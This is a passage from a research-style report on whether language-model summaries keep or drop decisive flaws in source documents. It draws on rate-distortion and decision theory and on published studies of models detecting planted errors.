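The choice of unit may also explain a disagreement between the two studies. Zhou and colleagues found that models from the same family, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, resembled each other more than models of the same size did. *Behavioral Analysis* compared whole claims and found no consistent family resemblance. Models from one developer may share a vocabulary but select much the same facts as other developers' models.

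Zhou and colleagues also trained small networks to predict each word's importance from the open models' internal activity. The predictions were best in the middle and later layers. They were clearly better with the real models than with copies whose parameters had been replaced by random values, so the signal came from what the models had learned. The researchers also recorded attention weights, which control how much each word influences the processing of the others, before the model had written anything. Some of these weights already matched the model's eventual choices well in the chat conversations, but the match was weak for news.

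Models therefore seem to make part of the selection while reading. These experiments predict which words the model goes on to use, so they can't show whether the sentence about the pupils who left produces a strong signal that the model later ignores, or never produces one.

### Beginning, middle and end

A detail's position in a document could affect whether a summarizer keeps it, regardless of its content. For years, copying the first few sentences was one of the hardest baselines to beat in news summarization. In the summaries that Zhou and colleagues collected, the models showed a moderate bias towards the beginning of a text, much weaker than that of a method that only looked at the opening words. The bias was strongest for news, where reporters put the main facts first, and weakest for casual chats. It may reflect how each kind of writing is organized more than a fixed preference for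 the start.

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) studied summaries of long documents in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, matching each summary sentence to the part of the source that best supported it. Across scientific and medical papers and groups of news articles, sentences about the middle were usually less faithful to the source than those about the beginning or end. Faithfulness here means the accuracy of what a summary includes. When the researchers measured which parts of the source the summaries covered, they found either the same dip in the middle or a preference for the beginning.

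They then had GPT-4o summarize the same texts with the most important parts moved to the start, middle or end:

| Source | Original order | Important parts first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Five news articles | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| 100 documents | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

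For single papers, faithfulness hardly changed, and was highest with the important sections in the middle. The dip in the middle of papers may therefore depend more on what authors usually put there than on position. Methods and detailed results are harder to summarize accurately than an introduction, wherever they appear. Position mattered much more with 100 documents, where Wan and colleagues suggest that models draw mainly on the end of a very long input.

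Small differences in this table may not mean much, because an automatic checker produced the scores. When Wan and colleagues tested the checker against human judgments on eight datasets, its balanced accuracy averaged 63.3%, where guessing gives 50%. They also told GPT-4o to pay special attention to the middle, which made its summaries more faithful to the middle in two datasets. For medical papers, the summaries were more faithful to the middle when they told it to focus on the beginning instead.

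These results give little reason to think that position is the cause when a summary of a single report leaves out a flaw. The tutoring evaluator's faulty script is in an appendix, but nothing here suggests that a model would neglect it because it comes at the end. A single remark halfway through a large bundle of documents is more likely to be left out.

### Central, but not in LexRank's sense

Current models can be said to favour central content if "central" means the main people, events and findings. LexRank treats a sentence as central when its words recur in the other sentences. The models don't favour central content in that sense, because their choices differ too much from TextRank's.

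It is harder to tell whether models favour the *typical*. Adverse effects were a rare topic in the trial abstracts, and the models still kept them where they occurred. But side effects are a standard subject in medicine, and will have appeared many times in a model's training data. A script that skips one class out of six is not a standard subject in this way. Neither study of what models select could have shown how they treat a flaw like that, since one looked for topics that many documents share and the other looked at single words.

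The trial results may also overstate how well the models would do on full reports. An abstract's authors have already chosen which details of the method to include in its 290 words. Someone summarizing the whole paper has far more of these details to choose from, and most of them are harmless.

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The newest model was DeepSeek-V3.1, which Zhou and colleagues used in September 2025, and the other two studies used models from 2024 or earlier. The studies also show no clear trend to extrapolate to 2026 models. In the shrinking-summary experiment, newer and larger models made choices about what to keep that were closer to GPT-4o-mini's, but GPT-4o-mini's choices matched the experts' only weakly.

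When summarizing the tutoring report, a model like these would almost certainly keep the 6-point gain and the recommendation to fund the programme. It will probably also keep the assumption about the pupils who left if it treats that assumption as part of the main finding, but the astrophysics scores suggest that the assumption will be one of the first things cut if the model treats it as a limitation.

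## The mathematics of compressing a report for a decision

Whether a summarizer should cut that assumption depends on what the reader wants the summary for. *Rate-distortion theory*, the mathematics of compression that loses information, makes this precise. Claude Shannon introduced it in papers published in 1948 and 1959. The *rate* is the number of bits the compressed version uses per source item, and the *distortion* is a score for how much the reconstruction differs from the original. Once someone has decided how to score distortion, the theory gives the lowest rate that any method could achieve for any tolerated distortion.

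### What counts as a loss

*Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives a small example in which a source produces two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a code can store only one bit. One such code stores the first bit, and the decoder repeats it, turning 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. The messages 00 and 11 come back intact, while 01 and 10 each come back with one wrong bit. On average a quarter of the bits are wrong, and no other one-bit code does better.

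Suppose the first bit records whether test scores rose and the second whether the calculation is sound. A code that keeps the second bit also gets a quarter of the bits wrong, so the two codes score the same on this measure. But a reader who only wants to know whether the calculation is sound will get the wrong answer half the time from the code that keeps the first bit, and never from the code that keeps the second.

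The same thing happens with longer documents if every fact has equal weight, because omitting the day of the lessons then counts as much as omitting the skipped class. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) defines distortion as the dissimilarity between a text and its summary. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) notes that its framework would also work with other definitions of distortion, but leaves optimizing models for particular tasks to future work.

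An obvious alternative is to count wrong verdicts. Suppose that 5% of reports have a fatal flaw and that a summary only has to convey whether the report is sound. For a yes-or-no source like this, the lowest possible rate is

*R*(*D*) = *H*(*p*) − *H*(*D*)

where *p* is the share of flawed reports and *D* is the tolerated share of wrong verdicts. *H* is the *binary entropy*, which measures the average uncertainty of a yes-or-no question in bits:

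*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.05 the entropy is about 0.29 bits. If *D* is also 0.05, the two terms cancel and the rate is zero. The summary can be empty, because a reader who assumes every report is sound will be wrong only 5% of the time. *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* (2026) gives a related formula that reaches zero at the same point.

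A summarizer that never mentions a fatal flaw could therefore meet a target of 95% correct verdicts. All its errors would be flawed reports that the reader accepts, and a simple error count gives these the same weight as sound reports that the reader rejects.

### Choosing what to preserve

Choosing a distortion measure amounts to choosing which features of the source matter, as Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) point out in *The information bottleneck method*. Their method starts from the question that the compressed version has to answer. If *X* is the report, *T* the summary and *Y* the answer, the best summary is the one that minimizes

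*I*(*T*; *X*) − β *I*(*T*; *Y*)

Here *I* is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term measures how much of the report the summary retains, which should be small. The second measures how much the summary reveals about the answer, and β sets its weight relative to the first. When β is zero, only the first term counts, so a blank summary is best.

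Suppose a report covers one of eight equally common subjects, so specifying its subject takes 3 bits. Whatever the subject, the report has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw. A careful reader can tell from the text what the report is about and whether it has a fatal flaw.

If *Y* is the answer to "what is this about?", the best summary gives only the subject, because mentioning the flaw would lengthen the summary without revealing anything about the subject. If *Y* is the answer to "is this work sound?", the best summary gives only the verdict. In this example, the verdict is worth including once β exceeds 1.

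If the summary has to answer both questions, the relevant information comes to 3.29 bits, and the flaw accounts for 9% of it. A summary that gives the subject and omits the flaw therefore keeps 91% of the relevant information. This means the flaw can get little weight even when one of the questions is about soundness.

The method also requires the joint distribution of *X* and *Y*. Tishby and colleagues assume it is available and leave estimating it outside their paper. For soundness, this means knowing which features of a report indicate a fatal flaw, and a summarizer may not know that.

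A summary also can't contain more information about *Y* than the report does because, as *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) explains, it gets all its information about *Y* from *X*. The tutoring report leaves out the sixth class's scores, so no summary of it could establish whether the bug is fatal. However, mutual information includes everything an ideal reader could work out, so the faulty loop counts as information about soundness even if no real reader would notice it.

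### A reader who accepts or rejects

Bits don't measure the losses that result from decisions. Suppose a reader must accept or reject each report. The loss is 100 for accepting a flawed report, 10 for rejecting a sound one, and 0 for a correct decision. As before, 5% of reports have a fatal flaw.

With no other information, accepting every report gives an average loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5 per report, and rejecting every report gives 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so the reader should accept. If the chance of a flaw is *q*, rejecting gives the smaller average loss when 100*q* is greater than 10(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is above 1/11, or about 9.1%.

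Now give the reader summaries that mention a fatal flaw with probability *r* when there is one, and never invent one. The reader rejects any report whose summary mentions a flaw. A clean summary is ambiguous, because the report may be sound or the summarizer may have dropped the flaw. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flaw behind a clean summary is

0.05(1 − *r*) / (0.05(1 − *r*) + 0.95)

This is never above 5%, so the reader accepts every report with a clean summary. Losses come only from flawed reports whose summaries leave out the flaw. These make up 0.05(1 − *r*) of all reports, and each causes a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 5(1 − *r*).

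| Chance that the summary keeps a flaw (*r*) | Chance of a flaw behind a clean summary | Expected loss per report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

A summarizer that drops four out of five fatal flaws still produces clean summaries that are right 96% of the time. A reader who investigated 25 of them would expect to find one flawed report. The 96% is high mostly because most reports are sound, so it doesn't show that the summaries are reliable.

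### What it is worth to know

The engineer Ronald Howard developed a general method for putting a price on information in *Information Value Theory*, a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He objected that Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities. By that measure, if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either contains the same amount of information.

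Howard imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown fact. Learning the fact is worth the difference between the expected profit with the clairvoyant's help and the expected profit without it. Nobody knows the answer yet, so the calculation averages over all possible answers, weighted by how likely each seems beforehand.

His example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its competitors' lowest bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add 1/96 to that profit, but learning the competitors' lowest bid would add 27/96. The competitors' lowest bid has only twice the range, yet it is 27 times as valuable to know, because the company can use it to win the contract at the highest possible price.

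Learning both facts would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. Details can therefore be worth more together than separately, as with the two flaws in the tutoring report that were decisive only in combination.

The reader who accepts or rejects reports would reduce the expected loss from 5 to zero by always knowing the correct verdict. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 5 per report, and no summary or review can be worth more than that to a reader with the same losses. Summaries that keep a fifth of the flaws are worth 1, and those that keep nine tenths are worth 4.5.

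### Before and after the error is known

So far the summarizer has kept or dropped a flaw as if it knew which detail was the flaw. Usually it has to choose from many details that might be wrong. Suppose a report's conclusion depends on 20 steps, such as collecting the scores, matching them to pupils and averaging the classes. Each step has a 0.25% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and any wrong step is fatal. The chance that at least one is wrong is

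1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 4.9%

which is close to the 5% in the example. About one report in 20 fails, yet each step is right 399 times out of 400.

Before anyone checks step 7, learning for certain whether it is correct is worth 0.25 to the reader, because there is a 0.25% chance that the answer will save the reader 100, and otherwise the reader accepts the report anyway. Learning that the step is correct only lowers the chance of a fatal flaw from 4.9% to 4.6%, far too little to affect the decision. But if someone checks the step and finds that it is wrong, telling the reader is worth 100, or 400 times as much as the answer was worth before the check.

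The counterfactual test at the beginning of this report measures decisiveness after the error is known, but a summarizer usually has to choose which details to keep before then. Until Herndon and colleagues opened Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, the range of rows in one formula was just one of many details that could have been wrong. A summary of the debt paper that gave the range of every formula would have been absurd.

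A competent summarizer may therefore drop the fatal step. If all 20 steps seem equally risky and the summary has room to describe three, those three will include the fatal step in only about 15% of flawed reports. A reader must then notice that the step is wrong. If readers notice half the time, *r* is 0.075 and the expected loss falls only from 5 to about 4.6.

The summarizer can do better if it knows where errors tend to occur. Suppose one step has a 2% chance of being wrong and each of the other 19 has a 0.16% chance. The total risk is still about 5%, but a summary that described only the risky step would cover about 40% of fatal errors. An experienced reviewer knows some of this, and can ask how a trial assigned its patients before knowing whether the assignment was flawed.

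When all steps look equally risky, a summary with room for three drops any given step 85% of the time, whether that step is fatal or harmless. These figures therefore don't support the strong claim that compression selectively discards the decisive point. People notice the missing fatal step afterwards because somebody has found the flaw.

### The verdict needs very little space

If the summarizer does know the verdict, reporting it takes almost no room. An entropy of 0.29 bits means 1,000 verdicts would fit into about 290 bits, which is the space a computer normally uses for 36 English letters. Krishnamachari explains that such limits apply to long sequences, so a single verdict stored on its own would take a whole bit. Identifying which of the 20 steps was wrong would take about 4.3 more bits, but only for the flawed reports, so the average would rise to 0.5 bits per report.

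English is less compact than an ideal code, but "The average leaves out a class, and the true gain is below the threshold" is still only 14 words and fits easily in a 50-word summary. The hard part is finding out that the sentence is true. A longer summary can partly make up for not knowing this by giving readers more steps to check for themselves, but 20 steps is too long for a summary.

A summarizer can also work out that a step is wrong and still leave the error out because it was trying to describe the work's subject. Since it has already found the error, asking it a different question might be enough to get the error into the summary.

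### Readers with different stakes

A summary's value depends on who reads it. The 1967 lecture *Economics of Inquiring, Communicating, Deciding* treats communication channels the same way, judging a channel by its effect on a given user's payoff. But a published summary may have thousands of users with different payoffs.

If a reader loses 1,000 instead of 100 by accepting a flawed report, the reader should accept a report only when the chance of a flaw is below about 1%. Without summaries, the best choice is to reject everything, at an expected loss of 9.5. If summaries keep only 20% of flaws, a report with a clean summary still has a 4% chance of being flawed, so the reader should still reject everything. Summaries don't reduce the expected loss until *r*, the share of flaws they keep, reaches 0.81. At 0.9, the reader can accept reports with clean summaries, and the expected loss falls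 to 5.

The statistician David Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one experiment more informative than another if a decision maker can use it to match any risk attainable with the other, whatever the decision and its possible losses. He proved that this holds whenever the less informative experiment is equivalent to the better one with random noise added. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* likewise describes the worse signal as one that anyone could generate from the better one by extra randomization.

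By this standard, summaries that keep 90% of flaws are at least as good for every reader as summaries that keep 20%. Anyone could turn the first kind into the second by deleting the flaw, at random, from seven in nine of the summaries that mention it. The full report is at least as informative as any summary of it, since the summarizer worked from the report. A summary can be better only for readers who lack the time or skill to use the full report.

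Many summarizers can't be ranked in this way. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that when there are only two possible states, such as sound and flawed, the comparison depends on the two kinds of error, which here are missed flaws and false alarms. So far the summarizers have never raised a false alarm, which is unrealistic. The table compares a quiet summarizer that never raises one with an alarmist one that catches more flaws but reports a fatal flaw in 10% of sound reports.

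| | Quiet | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal flaws mentioned | 80% | 90% |
| Sound reports wrongly described as flawed | 0% | 10% |
| Information about soundness | 0.21 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Expected loss if accepting a flawed report costs 100 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Expected loss if accepting a flawed report costs 1,000 | 9.50 | 5.95 |

About two thirds of the alarmist summarizer's warnings are false, because sound reports far outnumber flawed ones. The reader with less at stake does better with the quiet summarizer, and the reader with more at stake with the alarmist one. The quiet summaries contain nearly twice as much information about soundness, so they score higher under the information bottleneck. But they are of no use to the high-stakes reader, because even a clean summary leaves slightly more than a 1% chance of a flaw.

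If the alarmist summarizer called more than about 47% of sound reports flawed, the reader with less at stake would do better to ignore its warnings and accept every report.

### Flaws that are only sometimes fatal

The model also divides reports into sound and flawed, but a mistake like the skipped class can be fatal in one report and harmless in another.

Suppose that 5% of reports have a fatal bug and another 20% have an identical-looking bug that makes no difference. If a summary mentions the bug but not its effect, the chance that it is fatal is 5/25, or 20%. With the original loss values, the reader should reject every report whose summary mentions the bug. This wrongly rejects the 20% of reports with harmless bugs, giving an expected loss of 2, compared with 5 if the summaries never mentioned the bug. Summaries that gave the corrected result would reduce the expected loss to zero.

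If harmless bugs were more than ten times as common as fatal ones, the same reader should ignore any mention of a bug that doesn't give its effect. A summary could then keep every fatal flaw word for word and still not help the reader decide. Some decisions also aren't yes-or-no. A district deciding how much money to give the tutoring programme would want the corrected gain, since 3 points and 4.9 points both miss the threshold but might justify different amounts.

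Finally, the model assumes that readers know how often summaries leave out fatal flaws, which real readers rarely do. Suppose the high-stakes reader thinks *r* is 0.9 when it is 0.2. The reader accepts every report with a clean summary, including the 4% of all reports whose summaries omit a fatal flaw, and loses an average of 40 per report. Without summaries, the same reader would have rejected every report and lost an average of 9.5.

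## Whether the summarizer recognizes the flaw

The last section treated *r*, the share of fatal flaws that summaries keep, as a single number. For a flaw that the report contains but doesn't state, *r* combines two chances. A summarizer can't warn anyone about the skipped class until it notices that the loop skips one, and even then it may write about something else. Therefore

*r* = *d* × *i*

where *d* is the chance that the summarizer detects the flaw and *i* is the chance that it includes a flaw it has detected.

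Suppose one summarizer detects only a fifth of fatal flaws but mentions every one it detects, while another detects all of them but mentions only a fifth. Both have an *r* of 0.2, so their readers lose the same amount. A different request might be enough to fix the second summarizer, but the first needs to get better at detecting flaws.

The formula doesn't cover the case where a summarizer misses the flaw but happens to include enough detail for a reader to find it. For example, a summarizer might report that the script averages classes one to five without seeing anything wrong with that, and a reader who knows that six classes took part could work out that one was left out.

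Both chances depend on what the model is asked to do. A model told to find errors will probably check figures that it would pass over when summarizing. Most experiments use such instructions, so they measure *d* under favourable conditions. These instructions also give the model little reason to leave out an error it has found, so *i* is close to 1 and the share of errors it reports is roughly *d*.

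### Error searches with older models

Researchers score these searches by *recall*, the share of known errors that a model finds, and *precision*, the share of its reported errors that are real. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 91 errors from 83 recent papers. The original authors had acknowledged every error, correcting 59 and retracting their papers over the other 32. Son, Hong and colleagues gave ten models the text and images of each paper and asked them to list all errors. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, or about 15 false alarms for every error it found. Pooling four of its attempts raised recall to 37.8%.

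This test is realistic because it uses real errors, but Son and colleagues removed those that a reader could detect only with outside data or code. They would therefore have excluded the range error in Reinhart and Rogoff's unpublished spreadsheet.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing decisive flaws. The researchers had language models pick out the key claims of machine-learning papers and rewrite passages so that one of the claims no longer held. In five separate sessions, leading models then searched 713 such cases and listed up to ten suspect passages for each, most serious first. GPT 5 included the planted error in its list 39.1% of the time. The score is low partly because the researchers discarded errors that seemed too easy to find, including any that the model that planted them could find in a fresh session. This filtering left only 7% of the errors GPT 5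 planted and 39% of those Gemini 2.5 Pro planted.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors. The hardest kind required reasoning across a document, as when the text gives growth as 10.9% and a later table shows 5.7%. GPT-4o found 57% of these errors, but only 28% of what it reported was correct. Human checkers found 44%, and 85% of what they reported was correct. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had also generated the errors. A score combining precision and recall fell from 40% to 17% as the documents grew from about 2,500 to 50,000 words.

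An even weaker result came from a task that resembles checking a summary. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten documents and a table of information that a person had copied from them. They had planted 39 errors in the table, such as swapped rows and wrong dates, and the model detected two.

All four studies tested older models, even the finance benchmark from August 2026, so their scores are mainly useful as history.

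### What 2026 models find

Newer models do much better. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints from astrophysics and machine learning, all posted after the models' training cutoffs. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, found 71% and 77%. It combines several models with software that checks equations, runs calculations and retrieves cited papers.

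False alarms were also less of a problem. Most of the 12 systems had a false-positive rate below 10% on copies without planted errors. Comments about mathematics were the main source of false alarms.

These errors ranged from typos to abstracts that contradicted the rest of the paper, so many of them would not change a verdict. Models were generally more likely to detect an error the more blatant it was. This is weak evidence against the idea that models overlook exactly what matters most, because how blatant an error is doesn't determine whether it is decisive.

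Being able to run code seems to help. Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, found 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. The same underlying model found 79% working from the text alone, although the margins of error overlap. An agent could find the tutoring bug by running the loop and counting the classes it visits.

Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* GPT-5.5 caught 71, the weakest system caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were deletions of something the paper should have mentioned. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, but combining different models did. This fits the earlier finding that a second summary from the same model mostly repeats the choices made in the first.

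The result may not be limited to psychology. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a test on papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and mathematics. Litvak reports that the best configuration found 71.6% of the planted errors.

Some of the rise in detection from 21% to over 70% in about a year must be real progress, but the two figures come from different kinds of error. Son and colleagues used mistakes that scientists had made without noticing, while the later experiments used mistakes that someone had inserted into finished papers. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly everything, and it took several rounds to make the errors harder. A detection rate therefore depends on which errors the researchers planted, and nobody knows how closely these resemble natural ones.

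### Too many findings for a summary

A model searching for errors can report everything it finds, but a 200-word summary might have room for only three comments. In Litvak's experiment, the best run of GPT-5.5 produced 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. Many of the other comments may have been right, since the original papers also had faults, but Litvak didn't check them.

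The model therefore has to find flaws and rank them. The experiment by Xi and colleagues gives an idea of how well GPT 5 could do this, because GPT 5 listed its ten suspect passages in order of seriousness. The table counts an error as detected if GPT 5 found it anywhere in those passages, and assumes that a summary would mention only the top of the list.

| Findings the summary has room for | Planted error among them (*r*) | Share of detected errors included (*i*) |
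|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 23% |
| 3 | 19.2% | 49% |
| 6 | 30.0% | 77% |
| 10 | 39.1% | 100% |

A summary with room for only one warning would omit more than three quarters of the planted errors that GPT 5 had found. Each of these errors undermined one of the paper's key claims, so a good ranking should usually have put them near the top. The papers may have contained worse mistakes of their own, but all had passed peer review, so such mistakes probably don't explain most of the shortfall. GPT 5 is now an old model, and these results don't show whether newer models rank their findings better.

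A summarizer that mentions only the problems it is sure of saves space but misses more problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares models' reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals with a rubric drawn from human experts. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 94% but raised only 27% of the points on the rubric. Two Claude Opus models had a precision of 71% to 76% and raised 38% to 39% of the points. These models differ much as the quiet and alarmist summarizers in the last section do.

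### When nobody asks for errors

People who want a summary of a report usually ask for one without mentioning errors. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers plant an error in a document, ask a model only to summarize it, and check whether the summary mentions the error. The nearest evidence comes from automatic peer reviews, where the request invites criticism but doesn't always specify what to check.

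Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and had two freely downloadable models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review them. The models reported 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper's claims. If the added instruction changed only what the models reported, their ordinary reviews had mentioned about 55% of the errors they detected. But the instruction probably also made them check more carefully, so the experiment can't separate *d* from *i*.

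Zubeldia and colleagues made a similar comparison with stronger models. One version of the request was a single sentence asking for a referee report. The other was 978 lines long and told the model in detail how to check a paper. In the astrophysics papers, the models found these shares of the errors:

| Model | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
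| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

Gemini found three times as many errors when it had detailed instructions, but they made little difference for GPT-5.5. For the strongest models, a general request may be becoming almost as effective as a specific one. GPT-5.5 still wouldn't necessarily mention 60% of errors in a summary, because a summarizer, unlike a referee, isn't usually expected to criticize.

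Suppose the summarizer detected 60% of fatal flaws and mentioned a fifth of those. Then *r* would be 0.12, and for a reader who loses 100 by accepting a flawed report, the expected loss would fall only from 5 to 4.4. The one-fifth figure is a guess. It could be too high, since the summaries of astrophysics papers described earlier almost never kept even the limitations the authors had stated. It could also be far too low for an error that a model recognizes as fatal.

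*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) uses a design that would suit a direct test of whether a summarizer recognizes a flaw. The researchers took nearly 150 papers and made small edits that broke the link between results and conclusions, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. Automatic systems then reviewed the original and edited versions. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews' tone, their scores or how much they discussed the soundness of the research. The researchers measured average changes and did not look for particular comments, so some reviews may still have mentioned a flaw.

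They also made harmless edits, such as changing American spelling to British, to see how much reviews vary when nothing important has changed. A summary experiment could use the same pairs of papers. If the summaries of the sound and unsound versions make the same recommendation with the same confidence, the flaw had no effect on what the reader learns. Asking the model in a separate session to find errors in the unsound version would show whether it can detect the flaw. The experiment would also need the matching harmless errors described at the start of this report.

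### Descriptions of faulty code

Code is a good place to look for undetected flaws, because a program does what its instructions specify, whatever its author intended. Suppose the tutoring script has a function called "mean gain of all classes", with a comment describing it as an average over the six classes, but the loop stops after five. A model asked to describe the script might write that it calculates the average gain of all six classes, because the name, the comment and the rest of the report suggest this and only the loop contradicts it.

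To test the model, someone could take a correct script, move the end of the loop by one, leave the name and comment alone, and ask for a new description. Programmers call a small deliberate change like this a *mutation*. If the model still writes "all six classes", it has described what the script was meant to do instead of what it does. If it writes only that the script "calculates an average gain", the result is harder to interpret, because that is true of both versions. The request should therefore ask for enough detail that a correct description of one version would be wrong for the other. The test should also include mutations that don't change the result, such as running through the classes in reverse order, to catch models that report a problem whenever the code looks unusual.

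*A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports a small experiment of roughly this kind. Models wrote one-sentence summaries of database queries, some of which contained deliberate errors. The researchers scored the accuracy of the summaries separately from whether the models signalled a problem, and also counted false alarms. One DeepSeek model called 47% of the 15 correct queries defective and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, while two other models raised no false alarms. With so few queries, even a model that raised none could have an underlying false-alarm rate of about 20%. Queries are also much shorter than most analysis scripts, so a model has less context for working out what the code should do.

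### Silent repair

When a model describes the script as averaging all six classes, it has replaced an odd fact in the source with the one that a reader would expect. This is *silent repair*, and it does more damage than leaving the detail out. The tutoring summary could contain any of these sentences:

| Sentence in the summary | What the district official can learn from it |
|---|---|
| "The average leaves out the sixth class." | The reported gain is unreliable |
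| "The script averages classes one to five." | The same, if the official remembers that there were six classes |
| "Scores rose by 6 points on average." | Nothing about the bug |
| "The script averages all six classes." | A false reason to trust the result |

The last sentence might also pass a careless check for faithfulness. The report says that six classes took part and gives an average for the programme, so a checker that read only the prose would find apparent support for that sentence.

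Readers silently repair flaws all the time, and it is often harmless. In Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, a reviewer noticed that the phrase "inhalation of 100%" was missing the word "oxygen". Anyone summarizing that passage would sensibly add the word.

One of Alharbi's example errors is much more serious. The original paper said the researchers had trained and tested their system on separate data. The altered version said they had used the same data for both, which would make the test almost worthless, since a system can do well on examples it has already seen. Because separate data is standard practice, a summarizer could easily write "the researchers tested the system on separate data" out of habit. In this experiment that would have been a fair reading, because other passages in the paper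 still described the separate data. But if researchers really had tested on their training data, the same sentence would hide a fatal flaw.

There is some evidence that models add things they were not given. Half of the reviews that Alharbi's models wrote from text alone described figures the models had never received, although the models may have inferred some of these details from the surrounding text. But when Stewart-Evans and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet copy relevant passages from documents, only about 3 in 180 passages came from somewhere other than the specified document. Neither result shows a model replacing an odd fact with an expected one, but together they suggest that the risk is higher when a model writes freely than when it copies.

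Prior knowledge can also help a model recognize an error. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, some planted errors misreported what a cited paper had found. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which had no access to the cited papers, caught about a fifth of these errors in astrophysics but nearly 60% in machine learning. The researchers suggest that the models knew the machine-learning literature better.

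The same expectation could lead a summarizer to write the correct finding without mentioning that the paper got it wrong. *Mis-prompt* (2025), a benchmark for how models handle errors in the text they receive, treats detecting an error and correcting it as separate tasks. When a summarizer corrects an error silently, a reader can't tell from the summary alone whether it detected the error and left it out or never registered what the source said.

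### When experts want the error left out

Some readers want summaries to leave errors out. Lozano and colleagues had ten headache specialists compare summaries of medical research written by other specialists with summaries by three language models. Some of the specialists' comments asked that summaries not repeat "wrong information" from a mistaken source, or drug doses that appeared in trials but that doctors do not use in practice. This is thin evidence, as only two of the 23 optional comments raised these concerns. Still, the preference is easy to understand, because a doctor who wants to know how to treat cluster headaches has no use for a wrong dose from one paper when several others give the right one.

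A doctor deciding whether to trust that one paper needs to know about the wrong dose. A summary that leaves it out or replaces it with the usual one makes the paper look more reliable than it is. The same summary would serve the first doctor well but seriously fail this one.

The difference is greater when the conclusion depends on the error. If a summary of twenty papers drops a bad source, the other nineteen may still support its conclusion. The tutoring summary is based on only one report. If a summarizer recognizes that the average is wrong and omits the faulty calculation but keeps the recommendation to fund the programme, the official loses the only chance to see why the recommendation may be wrong.

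Both kinds of reader could use a summary that gives the correct fact and identifies the source's error. For the headache paper, this might take one extra clause. For the tutoring report, the summarizer doesn't have the correct average, so it would have to state that the 6-point gain covers only five of the six classes and that the report doesn't support a decision either way.

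## Flaws that the report never mentions

Someone can read the faulty loop in the tutoring script, but the report contains nothing about the missing comparison group that a summary could keep. A summarizer can notice that flaw only by comparing the report with what it should have included.

A report is itself a summary of the work behind it. The evaluator made hundreds of small choices and described a few of them, so a summary of the report may lack a decisive detail because the report left it out.

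Silence is also ambiguous, because an evaluator may have taken a step without mentioning it. How much a reader should infer from silence depends on how often evaluators mention the step when they have taken it. Suppose that 50 of 100 evaluators use a comparison group and 48 of those 50 mention it. Then 52 reports don't mention one, and 50 of those (96%) come from evaluators who didn't use one. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 have a colleague check their script, but only 10 of them mention it. Then 90 reports don't mention a check, and 50 of those (56%) come from evaluators who skipped it, which is barely more than the 50% a reader would have assumed before reading the report.

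### Comparing the text with a fuller one

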